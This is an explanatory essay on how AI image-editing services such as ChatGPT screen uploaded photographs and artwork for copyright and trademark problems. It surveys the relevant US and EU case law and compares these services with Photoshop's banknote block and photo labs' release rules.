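# How an image model should respond when a user uploads someone else's protected work

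## What happens when a user uploads an image for editing

An image-editing model is a generative AI model that takes one or more pictures and an instruction, and returns a changed picture or a new one. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both offer image editing to the public. For example, a user uploads a photograph, types "put her on a beach instead of in this car park", and soon gets the edited photograph back. Users often upload their own pictures, but they also upload photographers' portraits, film stills, drawings of cartoon characters and company logos, which usually belong to someone else.

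A protected work is a picture, or something shown in a picture, for which copyright or trademark law reserves certain uses to the rights holder, the person or company that owns or controls the rights. Editing a protected work is not necessarily illegal. The user may be the rights holder, have the rights holder's permission, or want to do something the law allows anyone to do. The service usually has to respond without knowing whether any of these is true.

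Users upload too many images for staff to review each one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported in September that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with the models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. By early November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion. Both totals include images made from text alone, so the number of edited uploads is smaller, but even a small fraction of 4 billion is far more than any staff could look at.

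### One request, step by step

Suppose the user with the car-park photograph is using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks that the request has to pass. (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out a model's safeguards and test results.)

A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If it finds a violation, the service refuses the request and never runs the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the March 2025 version, in which the chat model talking with the user did this check and could decline to call the image generator.

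The next step is the input check, in which a classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories) or model inspects the uploaded image and the instruction before generation. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which can read both images and text and which the company has trained to reason about the user's intent and content policy. It blocks the request if either the image or the text violates policy. OpenAI also analyses the two together to catch malicious edits. The combination matters a good deal for questions of ownership. An instruction to "remove the writing in the corner" is harmless if the writing is a date stamp on a family snapshot, but if it is an agency's watermark on a stock photograph, the edit would remove a mark of ownership.

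If nothing has stopped the request, the model generates the picture. OpenAI described its 2025 model as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image as a sequence, predicting each piece from the upload, the instruction and the pieces it has already generated. If a user asks to put a friend from a photo on a beach, a model of this kind redraws the whole picture, including the friend, rather than cutting her out and pasting her onto a new background. How closely she resembles the original depends on how well the model preserves detail.

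Finally, the safety reasoning model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. This output check can find things the user never asked for. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the model one of OpenAI's charts and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The model also gave the raccoon a mug with the OpenAI logo, which the instruction had not mentioned. Nobody is likely to object to that mug, but another company's logo could be a problem in a picture meant for an advertisement, and checking the instruction alone would not reveal that the logo would appear.

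The arrangement has been fairly stable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the same three checks, and OpenAI says it built the 2.5 safeguards on the same foundations. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, released in November.

An outsider can learn from the 2.5 card where a check for protected work would sit, but very little about which requests it would block. The card's test results cover categories such as sexual content, hate, extremism and self-harm, but not copyright or trademark. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI named the transformation of uploaded images as a new source of risk, though its examples were harm to the people depicted and instructions for making weapons. OpenAI evidently does block some requests over ownership. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's video app Sora 2 has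 rejected prompts with a warning about "similarity to third-party content".

### Why an upload differs from a text prompt

When a user types "draw Pikachu on a skateboard", the character's appearance has to come from what the model learned in training. The developer can therefore exercise some control by keeping pictures of the character out of the training data or blocking prompts that contain its name. When a user uploads a picture of Pikachu and types "put him on a skateboard", the picture supplies the appearance. The model can make the edit even if it never trained on pictures of the character, and the instruction contains no name for a filter to match.

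In 2025, OpenAI added a refusal for requests to generate an image in the style of a living artist, after noticing that its model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them. If a user uploads a living artist's painting and asks for "another one like this", the prompt names nobody, so a check would have to recognise the painting to catch the request.

The copy can also be much closer. A model that draws from memory may get a costume or a face slightly wrong, whereas a model that has the original as input can reproduce it in detail. In Willison's test, the chart's title, axes and climbing blue line were all still there behind the raccoon. Developers compete on how little of the original their models change. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at editing only what the user asked for, and tells developers that their users can replace a single element, such as a product or a background,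 while keeping the subject, composition and brand treatment. For Images 2.6, it promises characters, products and brand details that remain consistent from one edit to the next. Both a retailer who wants its own product shot on six different backgrounds and someone who wants to pass off a stranger's product shot as their own need this consistency.

OpenAI describes each new edit as building on the earlier ones, so by the fifth instruction in a long session, the model is editing an image that the service itself produced. That image may still contain most of a photograph the user uploaded at the start. A check applied strictly to uploads but not to the service's own output would miss it.

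A picture rarely shows who owns it. Some files carry a watermark, a signature, a copyright notice, or metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) that names the photographer, but many carry none of these. A screenshot usually leaves the metadata behind, and a crop can remove the signature. An unmarked picture may still be protected, since in most countries copyright exists without a mark. The marks that AI services add to their own pictures don't establish who holds the rights either. OpenAI attaches metadata in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark called SynthID to help people identify pictures made with its tools.

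ChatGPT refused to remove the text of a watermark from a photograph uploaded by a TechRadar reviewer, but readily edited the reviewer's other uploads. This was probably because only the first picture had a visible mark and came with a request to remove it. The reviewer concluded instead that ChatGPT can edit images "that aren't copyrighted", but almost any recent photograph is under copyright, including whatever the reviewer uploaded.

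In one respect, an upload is easier to handle than a text prompt, because the service has the picture before it generates anything and can compare it with known works or look for marks. With a text prompt, the service has to guess what the model will draw or wait for the output.

### What the law can protect in one picture

If there is a mural behind the friend in the car park, a cartoon character on her T-shirt and a maker's logo on her shoes, the picture may involve four rights holders.

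The photograph itself is one protected work, and the rights in it normally start with the person who took it, because that person chose the framing, the light and the moment. The rights in the mural belong to its painter. The character on the T-shirt probably belongs to a studio, and copyright can protect the character as well as the particular drawing, so a picture of the same character in a new pose may still count as a copy. The logo mainly falls under trademark law, which protects signs that identify who made a product. The main purpose of that law is to prevent people from being misled about where goods come from, and a logo on a shoe in a private snapshot doesn't mislead anyone about that.

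The edit affects each protected part differently. Replacing the car park with a beach removes the mural but leaves the character, the logo and whatever the photographer contributed to the figure in the foreground. If the user had instead asked for a close-up of the wall without the friend, the mural would be nearly all that remained. A service therefore has to check which protected parts are still in each result, rather than label the upload "protected" once.

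The friend's face raises a separate issue because a face is not a copyright work. Laws on privacy and likeness give the person shown a say in how a photo is used, while copyright gives the photographer a say. These can be different people even in ordinary cases. For example, a couple who upload their wedding pictures are the people shown, but the photographer may well hold the copyright.

Services also restrict edits to images of people, whoever owns the image, and these refusals can look to the user like refusals over protected work. On Google's AI forum, Terry_Mingle, in *Image generation keeps failing with 'Content blocked'*, complained that every attempt to get new poses from an uploaded photograph of a fashion model was blocked. The reply was that the system treats images of real people as sensitive for safety reasons. In a clearer case, described in the 2025 addendum, OpenAI used a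 classifier to sort uploads into those with no photorealistic person, those with an adult and those with a child, and at launch it allowed no edits to photorealistic pictures of children. Even a parent who had taken the picture and owned every right in it would have been refused. Anyone studying how a service handles protected work needs to exclude these cases.

### Recognition, protection and permission

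People who argue about refusals tend to treat three questions as one: whether the system recognises the work, whether the law protects it, and whether this use of it is unauthorised. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Sora 2 offers the clearest examples of a system refusing characters that it recognizes but that copyright no longer protects. About a week after the app's launch, following complaints from journalists and apparently from rights holders, it began to refuse prompts for Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula, all of which 404 Media tested as public-domain characters. Studios may still own the versions of Winnie the Pooh and Dracula in later films, but the original Dracula comes from an 1897 novel. These were text prompts for video, but a check on uploaded images could make the same mistake with a scan of an old book illustration.

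A similarity check can wrongly flag an image that doesn't copy any particular work. *The guardrails need a reform*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes making the sixth issue of an original comic in the "rubber hose" style, the bendy-limbed look of early cartoons. ChatGPT blocked the images for similarity to third-party properties. The writer says that every character was original and that anyone is free to use the style. Copyright does not generally cover a style as such, so if the account is accurate, the system matched something the law does not protect.

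The opposite case, in which a work is protected but not recognised, is probably far more common. Copyright covers an unknown amateur's holiday photograph as well as a film poster, but a classifier has no basis for recognising the photograph. A service that acts only on what it recognises will protect famous characters much better than ordinary photographers' work.

Unauthorised use is the hardest of the three for the service to establish. An artist's own drawing is a protected work, but the artist has the right to change it. Another post on the same forum, *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT’s image-generation tools almost useless*, includes edits to artwork "that the user created and owns" among the requests that ChatGPT occasionally rejects. The post does not identify the rule behind those rejections, and two forum complaints don't show how often this happens. The upload looks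 the same whether it comes from the artist, from a client with a licence or from someone who copied it off the artist's website. Much also depends on whether the user goes on to print one copy for a bedroom wall or sell a thousand, and the service normally has no information about that.

Mistakes are therefore unavoidable. A wrong refusal turns down a request that the service's policy allows, and a wrong compliance makes an edit that the policy forbids. The policy may be stricter or looser than the law. For example, OpenAI described its refusal to imitate living artists as a conservative choice.

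### Five possible responses

A service can do one of five things with a request:

- Edit: make the change as the user asked for it.
- Edit with limits: make the change but hold back part of it, for example by replacing the background and leaving the watermark in place.
- Alternative edit: offer or make a changed version of the request that serves the user's purpose without copying the protected part.
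- Flag or ask: tell the user about a possible rights problem, or ask about permission, without refusing.
- Refuse: make no picture.

The checks OpenAI describes mostly produce the last of these. The safety reasoning model either allows a request or blocks it, and OpenAI mentions no way for it to ask the user a question. Flagging and asking require a model that can hold a conversation, which in ChatGPT means the chat model, and a user who is there to answer. Willison ran his test from a command line, sending a picture and an instruction and getting a picture back. A program built that way has no obvious place for a question about permission.

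Alternative edits already exist for other policy violations. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws, OpenAI trained the model to turn a request that would break its rules into a safe one. OpenAI describes this as a general safety measure and does not mention protected works, but the same training could presumably teach a model to draw a new cartoon mouse in place of a studio's. The user would receive the new mouse only if it passed the later checks. The comic artist on OpenAI's forum reports being blocked again after trying the rewordings that ChatGPT had suggested.

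## Establishing what the law forbids and whom it holds responsible

Copyright law has no separate rules for AI editing. If a rights holder sues over an edited picture, the court first compares it with the original to see whether the edit copied anything protected. If it did, the user may still be able to rely on an exception, such as fair use in the United States or parody in Europe. The company that ran the model may also be liable, though this is the least settled part of the law.

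### The rights to copy and adapt

In the United States, copyright law (17 U.S.C. 106) gives the rights holder the exclusive right to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies and display it publicly. A single edit can involve several of these rights. Moving a photographed figure onto a beach reproduces the figure, turning the photograph into a cartoon may adapt it, and posting either result on a public page displays it. Not knowing that the picture was protected is no defence, though an honest mistake may reduce the damages.

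In the EU, the InfoSoc Directive (2001/29) harmonises the rights to reproduce a work and communicate it to the public, but mostly leaves the right to adapt it to national law. Many member states let individuals copy a lawfully obtained work for private use. Someone in Germany who restyles a picture for her own wall is therefore legally safer than someone who posts the result. The US statute has no general exception for private copies of pictures, so an American user would have to argue fair use.

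A new picture infringes only if it contains something the law protects, so two pictures can look alike without infringement. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, compared the American and European tests for infringement in a July judgment about the music generator Suno and found that they largely coincide. The American courts it cites first compare the protected elements of the two works, then consider whether an ordinary listener or observer would find them substantially similar. Under EU law, courts consider whether creative elements of the original are recognisable in the new work.

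The closest ruling so far on an uploaded photograph came from the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf on 2 April 2026. A photographer who sells underwater portraits of dogs had applied for a preliminary injunction, a quick court order made before any full trial, against a former business partner who runs a dog school. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, he had uploaded one of her pictures to an AI program, prompted it for a new image and published the result on his website. She lost in both the lower court and the Higher Regional Court.

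*Copyright Protects Your Choices, Not Your Subject* (Shkurka, 2026) quotes the Düsseldorf court's rule that copyright in a photograph generally covers its composition, perspective, lighting and sharpness or blur, but not its subject. The photographer in that case had framed a dog tightly and with a shallow focus, so that little except its head and a red toy was visible. The AI image showed the whole dog in a flat comic style with exaggerated paws. The two pictures shared only their subject, a dog reaching for a toy under water, which anyone may depict.

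The lower court had also ruled against the photographer, but because it considered the AI image a "free adaptation", which German law permits. The appeal court rejected that reasoning because a free adaptation must itself be a creative work, and the man who made the AI image had not explained which prompts or creative decisions were his. heise online's *AI images in copyright law* reports that the judges also compared the two pictures element by element, rather than by overall impression as German courts used to do.

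This ruling helps people who restyle photographs much more than people who edit them. A user who asks for a new background usually wants the figure left alone, and the figure shows the photographer's choices of angle, light and focus. The better a model is at preserving the rest of the picture, the more protected material ends up in the result. The ruling has limited authority because it came from preliminary proceedings and does not bind courts outside Germany. However, Shkurka, writing for the law firm Briffa, thinks English courts draw the same line between a subject and a photographer's choices. The accounts of the case discuss only the picture the man published and report no decision on the upload, which also made a copy of the photograph.

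### Fair use and Warhol's portrait of Prince

An edit that copies protected material is still lawful in the United States if it is a fair use. Under Section 107, courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much of the original the user took, and the effect on the original's market. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* concerned something very close to restyling an upload.

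Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid $400 for a licence to use her portrait as an artist's reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration by cropping the head, flattening it and colouring it purple. He also made 15 further versions that the licence did not cover. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put an orange version on the cover of a commemorative issue, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

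On the first factor, the foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. Seven of the nine justices held that this was not enough. They looked only at the disputed use, the licence to the magazine, and found that both pictures served essentially the same purpose, as portraits of Prince to go with a story about him. If the purposes match and the use is commercial, the user needs a further justification for copying, such as commenting on the original. Justice Kagan, dissenting with the Chief Justice, objected that the majority gave almost no weight to how different Warhol's picture was.

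The foundation had not challenged the appeals court's findings on the other three factors, all of which favoured Goldsmith:

- Nature of the original: the photograph was a creative work, and Goldsmith had not published it.
- Amount taken: Warhol's prints kept the essence of her particular photograph, and not just the idea of a portrait of Prince.
- Effect on the market: the foundation was selling licences to magazines, and so was Goldsmith.

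When courts assess the effect of a defendant's conduct on the market, they also consider the harm that would result if similar conduct became widespread. LG München I quotes an earlier Supreme Court decision to this effect. This could count against a user whose edit millions of other people could also make at the press of a button.

Suppose a user uploads a photographer's portrait of a singer and asks for "flat blocks of colour, like a screen print". If the user sells the result to a magazine for an article about the singer, she is in much the same position as Warhol's foundation. If she shows the same edited image in a lecture about how colour changes the mood of that photograph, she has a different purpose and takes no business from the photographer, so she has a good chance of winning on fair use. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court considered only the magazine licence and expressed no opinion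 on whether Warhol infringed by making the prints or whether a museum could display them.

A service therefore cannot use the amount of change as a test of fair use. Warhol changed the photograph a good deal, and his foundation still lost. A critic who reproduces a whole photograph unchanged to discuss it can have a strong defence.

### Quotation, parody and pastiche in Europe

EU law has a closed list of exceptions, set out in the InfoSoc Directive, rather than an open-ended test like fair use. The exceptions for quotation, parody and pastiche are the most likely to matter for an edited picture.

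The quotation exception covers purposes such as criticism or review. The original must be lawfully public, the person quoting must name the author where possible, and the quotation may be no longer than its purpose requires. In 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, added that the person quoting must be entering into a dialogue with the work. A reviewer who circles a stray microphone in a film frame meets that requirement, but someone who cuts the actor out of the same frame for a party invitation does not.

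Under EU law, a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it and express humour or mockery. The EU's Court of Justice set that test in *Deckmyn* (2014), after a Flemish nationalist politician handed out calendars with an altered comic-book cover. The altered cover showed the mayor of Ghent, instead of the original character, throwing coins to people who were veiled or dark-skinned. The Court held that a parody need not be about the work it borrows from, but that a rights holder may have a legitimate interest in keeping the work from being associated with a discriminatory message. American courts, by contrast, require a separate justification for borrowing a work to make fun of something else.

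The latest ruling, from 14 April 2026, concerns pastiche and arose from a dispute about two seconds of a Kraftwerk track that two German composers had looped in a song. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it and uses some of its characteristic protected elements in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with it. That dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify, and the Court warned that the pastiche exception does not cover every creative reuse.

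The Court also held that nobody has to prove what the user intended. It is enough that a person who knows the original would recognise the pastiche. If a user uploads a film poster and asks for the family dog as the hero, in the same pose and under the same lettering, anyone who knows the film will probably see the tribute. Uploading an illustrator's drawing and asking for slightly different colours and no signature produces a hidden imitation.

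An image service can apply this objective test more easily than the first fair-use factor, because it can compare the finished picture with the original without knowing the user's plans. The service still has to recognise the original and judge whether the borrowing amounts to a dialogue, and that judgment can be difficult even for courts. The Court of Justice left the German judges to decide the Kraftwerk case, which was by then more than 20 years old.

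### Removing ownership marks

Erasing a watermark can itself break the law, separately from any copying. 17 U.S.C. 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information without authority from the copyright owner or the law. It also forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed this information without authority. Copyright management information includes the work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms of use, so a photographer's signature, a stock agency's watermark and the author field in a file's metadata can all qualify.

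The statute requires that a person remove the mark intentionally and know that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. In a civil case, reasonable grounds to know are enough.

Two photographers lost on the second requirement in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). They sued a company whose software had stripped the metadata from their pictures of houses for sale. A federal appeals court held that they had to show, for example through a pattern of earlier cases, that the company knew or had reason to know that infringement was likely to follow. Showing that missing metadata could make infringement easier in general was not enough.

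A photographer who has lost her clean file and asks a model to remove her own watermark breaks no rule, because she has the authority to remove it. A user who types "get rid of the watermark so I don't have to buy it" has given evidence of both states of mind. Most requests fall between these two. If the prompt is only "clean up the corner", the mark itself may be the best evidence. Stock agencies put large watermarks on previews and deliver clean files to paying customers, so someone who uploads a watermarked preview probably hasn't paid. A court could well decide that this gives a company reasonable grounds to know, but courts don't seem to have tested the question for image models.

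A model may also accidentally lose a mark, by garbling a signature as it redraws the picture or by saving the file without its metadata. This is not intentional removal. Some American trial courts have also limited the provision to copies that are identical to the original apart from the missing mark, which redrawn pictures rarely are. Other courts have rejected that limit.

Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a service that routinely erases marks could owe a very large sum. The EU has a similar rule in Article 7 of the InfoSoc Directive. Both rules apply to the person who removes the mark. When an editing model removes it, as Google's Gemini did for some users in 2025, a rights holder can argue that both the company and the user removed it.

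### Whether the company is liable

American law holds a company directly liable if it makes the infringing copy itself. A company can also be secondarily liable for someone else's infringement. The two main forms of secondary liability are contributory liability, which applies to those who help with or encourage the infringement, and vicarious liability, which applies to those who profit from an infringement they had the power to stop.

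The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox over subscribers who pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court reversed unanimously. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) quotes the central holding, that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough to make it liable. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a rights holder can now prove intent only by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

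An image-editing service with many lawful uses should be fairly safe from the claim that it is tailored to infringement. In the 1984 Betamax case, the Supreme Court protected the seller of a video recorder because the device had substantial lawful uses. A service faces more risk if it encourages infringement. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* says the file-sharing company Grokster lost in 2005 because it had marketed to known infringers, built its business on infringement and failed to develop filters. The Court also said in Grokster that a lack of filters would not prove intent by itself. An advertisement showing users how to put a studio's characters into their holiday photographs would therefore be much more damaging evidence than a weak input check.

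The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that *Cox* will generally make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had limited secondary liability unnecessarily. The decision did not change vicarious liability. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* recounts that Cox had already defeated the vicarious liability claim in the appeals court because it gained no direct financial benefit from the piracy. A service that charges per picture and inspects each one before delivery might find it harder to defeat such a claim.

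#### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Warner Bros. followed in September, and the federal court in Los Angeles has since combined the cases. The studios allege both direct and secondary infringement. Midjourney's main defence is that training on their pictures was fair use.

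Midjourney also asked the court to narrow the case, relying on the limits the Supreme Court set on secondary liability in *Cox*. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that Midjourney misreads a ruling about internet service providers, and that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The court does not appear to have published a decision on the request by early December 2026.

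The studios' second point looks sound because encouragement is one of the two routes to liability that *Cox* left open, but they will still have to prove it. Even if Midjourney succeeds on that point, the claim of direct infringement would presumably remain. The comparison with Cox is weaker for that claim because Midjourney's own computers produce the pictures, whereas Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen.

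The two sides are still gathering evidence. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests, as Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports. In the latest reported step, on 29 September, the judge approved a plan that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The case centres on characters that the models learned in training, so even a clear judgment may give little guidance on pictures that users upload.

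#### Who makes the copy

American courts usually look for the person whose deliberate act produced the copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that cable customers, not the cable company, made the copies when they pressed "record" on a system that stored programmes in the company's data centre. An image service could similarly argue that its users make the copies when they ask for a picture. A rights holder could answer that a recorder stores whatever is broadcast, while a generative model determines much of what the new picture looks like.

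German judges have been more willing to hold the AI company responsible. In the Suno case, staff and lawyers for GEMA, a society that manages composers' rights, entered the lyrics, title and genre of well-known songs, and Suno produced recordings substantially similar to the originals. Suno blamed the user, but the Munich court held Suno responsible because the prompts had specified no melody, harmony or rhythm and the music had come from a model that Suno had designed and trained. GEMA's side had entered one prompt 176 times, but the court did not regard this as steering the result because the wording never changed. The judges thought that Suno would also be a direct infringer under American law, though their view does not bind American courts. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final.

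GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI, over song lyrics, produced the same rule with a limit. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's public law database, the operator of a language model is responsible for infringing outputs because it controls them, but it can lose this control to a user who provokes the output. Simple prompts do not count as provocation. An appeal is pending.

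A user who uploads a film still and asks for a different hat on the actor is much closer to provoking the copy than GEMA was. She supplied every protected element, so the company could reasonably argue that she controlled the copying. The studio would reply that the company's model did the copying after its checks had inspected the still. But if she uploads a rough sketch of a mouse and gets back a studio's famous mouse, the protected part came from the model, so the reasoning in the Suno case applies directly. The Munich judgments dealt with typed prompts, so they don't settle the case of an uploaded film still.

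The Court of Justice may soon say more. On 3 November 2026 one of its Advocates General, who advise the judges, said in an opinion that Google's use of news articles in Gemini's answers may breach copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). The opinion does not bind the Court, and it concerns articles that Google's system retrieved itself, whereas in image editing the user supplies the work.

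Notice-and-takedown rules, which protect services that store users' files, may not help either, since the edited picture is one that the service generated.

### What the designer has to decide

For most requests, the legal answer depends on a fact that is in neither the upload nor the prompt. The examples below assume that the user has said only what is in the first column.

| Request | Likely position | What could change it |
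|---|---|---|
| "Take off the agency's watermark so I don't have to pay" | Unlawful | Very little |
| "Copy this new film poster for T-shirts I'm selling" | Unlawful | A licence from the studio |
| "Colour this engraving", with a scan of a print from the 1890s | Lawful in most countries | Protected additions by a modern artist |
| "Put my drawing on a blue background" | Lawful | Someone else made the drawing |
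| "Change the background", with a professional portrait | Unclear | The photographer's terms, and where the picture will appear |
| "Make this photo a cartoon" | Unclear | How much of the framing and light survives, and what the user does with the result |
| "Make our dog the hero of this poster" | Probably pastiche in the EU, less certain in the US | The country, and whether the user sells copies |

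A case is clear when the user has admitted a purpose or the picture is visibly old. Even when a user calls an image "my drawing", the model has only the user's word for it. For logos, too, the use matters more than the picture. A shoemaker's logo may be harmless in a birthday card but unlawful on a rival's shoebox.

None of these laws specifies whether a service should refuse an unclear request, ask a question or make the edit. After *Cox*, an American company has less reason to fear contributory liability for its users' conduct, but the Munich judgments give a company serving Germany a reason to block infringing outputs itself. A company operating in both countries can apply the stricter approach everywhere or vary its policy by location.

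Asking the user about her purpose would supply some of the missing facts, but others depend on what she does later. A woman may truthfully tell the service that she is turning a photographer's portrait into a screen print for her own wall, then license the print to a magazine a year later.

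## Comparing the rules of photo editors, print shops and sharing platforms

Photo labs, stock agencies, sharing platforms and makers of editing software all had to decide how to treat other people's pictures before generative editing existed. Their rules differ mainly in who has to show that a use is lawful, when anyone checks, and what a user can do about a mistake.

| Service | Who has to show that the use is lawful | When the check happens | What a wrongly blocked user can do |
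|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional editing software | Nobody, unless a rights holder complains | Never | Nothing to do, as the program blocks nobody |
| Banknote detection | Nobody can, because the program ignores the purpose | When the user opens the image | Get an approved image from the central bank |
| Photo labs | The customer | Before printing, or before handing over the prints | Bring a signed release |
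| Stock agencies | The photographer who submits the picture | Before the picture goes on sale, and after complaints | Re-edit the picture or appeal |
| Sharing platforms | The rights holder first, then an uploader who disputes the claim | At upload or after publication | Dispute the claim or send a counter-notice |

### Editing software that opens almost anything

Conventional editing software lets users change a picture by hand. A user can remove a watermark in Photoshop, Adobe's photo editor, by painting over it with the clone tool, which copies pixels from another part of the picture. The tool works the same way no matter who took the photograph.

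Adobe leaves the legal risk with the user. Its general terms of October 2025 require users to cover the company's losses if their content leads to a claim by someone else, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A rights holder who objects to an edited picture normally pursues the person who published it.

A program that demanded proof of permission for each file would slow down professional retouchers, who spend their working days on photographs that other people took. It would also protect hardly anyone, since most edited pictures never cause a dispute. That reasoning applies equally to an editing model. However, photographers also had some protection because erasing a large watermark by hand takes skill and patience, whereas a user can get an editing model to do it with a one-sentence request.

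### The block on banknotes

Photoshop does refuse to open one kind of picture, detailed images of banknotes. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that Adobe added this counterfeit deterrence system at the request of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a consortium of central banks. *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, a 2004 announcement from the Bank for International Settlements, says that several leading hardware and software makers adopted the system voluntarily.

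The group keeps the detection method secret, even from Adobe. In *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), the security researcher Steven Murdoch tried to work it out by feeding altered images of banknotes to Photoshop and a rival program. His results suggest that the software does not rely on the EURion constellation, the pattern of small rings that colour photocopiers recognise, although people had assumed it did. When Murdoch cropped a £10 note but kept every known instance of the pattern, the software did not detect it. Including one more column of pixels at the edge triggered detection, even with the rings blanked out.

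The code came from Digimarc, a digital watermarking company. One of its patents, *Methods and devices for recognizing banknotes and responding accordingly* (Rhoads, 2002), describes slightly altering the fine lines of a banknote so that they carry hidden data. Photoshop may rely on such a mark, though the patent isn't proof that it does.

Murdoch also noticed that the program quickly opened ordinary pictures and quickly blocked unaltered banknotes, but took a few seconds longer on some altered ones. He inferred that it runs a series of tests, each adding to a score, and stops once the score is clearly high or clearly low. Some pieces of a £20 note about 320 pixels square were enough to trigger the block, but rotating a piece by about 11 degrees could prevent detection. Murdoch never got the software to block anything that wasn't a banknote. Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they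 blocked too many innocent images, so it evidently preferred to miss some banknotes.

Photoshop's block on banknote images also affects people with lawful reasons to copy them. *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004), an email to officials at the Federal Reserve and other agencies, forwarded a draft statement that Kevin Connor of Adobe had written in response to an "online outcry". Connor conceded that Photoshop would stop people from scanning their own banknotes even for legal purposes, and referred them to central banks, which supply images that Photoshop can open. GCN (2004) reported that the banking group had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature, so many customers presumably discovered it when a file wouldn't open.

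The complaints have continued. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, Ripps (2025) reported that Photoshop would not open his photograph of a receipt and some cash. He quoted US rules that permit one-sided colour illustrations of banknotes if they are less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size, and if the maker destroys the files afterwards. An Adobe community manager replied with a link to an explanation of the system. An approved image from a central bank would not have helped Ripps, since the cash was part of his own photograph. Hyperallergic's *What Happens When You Try to Photoshop Money* makes the related complaint that differences between countries' rules don't matter if Photoshop blocks banknotes everywhere.

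Even so, the block does ordinary users little harm. Central banks design banknotes, so they can build in a mark for software to detect. Few people have a lawful reason to make a detailed copy, and many of those who do can use an approved image. A missed counterfeit also hurts someone who had no part in making it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody reimburses a person who accepts a fake note.

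Photographs rarely carry a mark designed for detection, and people often copy them lawfully. Photographers could add hidden marks, and editing services could agree to look for them, but a service that blocked every marked picture would turn away people who had paid for the right to edit one.

### Photo labs and the signed release

Portrait studios often sell prints but keep the copyright, so a customer who wants more copies from a cheaper lab may need the studio's permission. Walmart requires its photo centre customers to warrant that they own their pictures or have permission to copy them. It can also demand a signed release for any photograph that carries a photographer's mark or looks professional. If the customer has no release, Walmart returns the picture unprinted, with instructions for obtaining one. ConductAtlas' *Photo Center Copyright Release Requirement* found the release clause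 in Walmart's terms as recently as May 2026.

Labs have good reason not to rely on the customer's word. In the 1980s, the portrait chain Olan Mills sent a private investigator to order enlargements from Linn Photo, a lab in Iowa. The portraits had copyright notices on the front and back. The lab had the investigator sign a form stating that he owned the photograph and would protect the lab from any liability. In *Olan Mills, Inc. v. Linn Photo Co* (Hansen, 1991), the trial judge ruled for the lab because Olan Mills had authorised the investigator to order the copies.

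A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1994. Church Law & Tax's *Olan Mills, Inc. v. Linn Photo, Inc* quotes the court's finding that, because the notices were clear, the lab "could not reasonably rely on its indemnification agreement". It also counted against the lab that Olan Mills had already warned it and that the court thought the lab had devised the form to escape liability (McDaniel, 1994, *Selected Recent Developments in Copyright Law*).

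The case shows that an editing service may gain little from a box marked "I own this image" if it makes the copy itself and the upload carries a clear copyright notice. The user's confirmation is more useful when the image is unmarked and nothing else contradicts the user.

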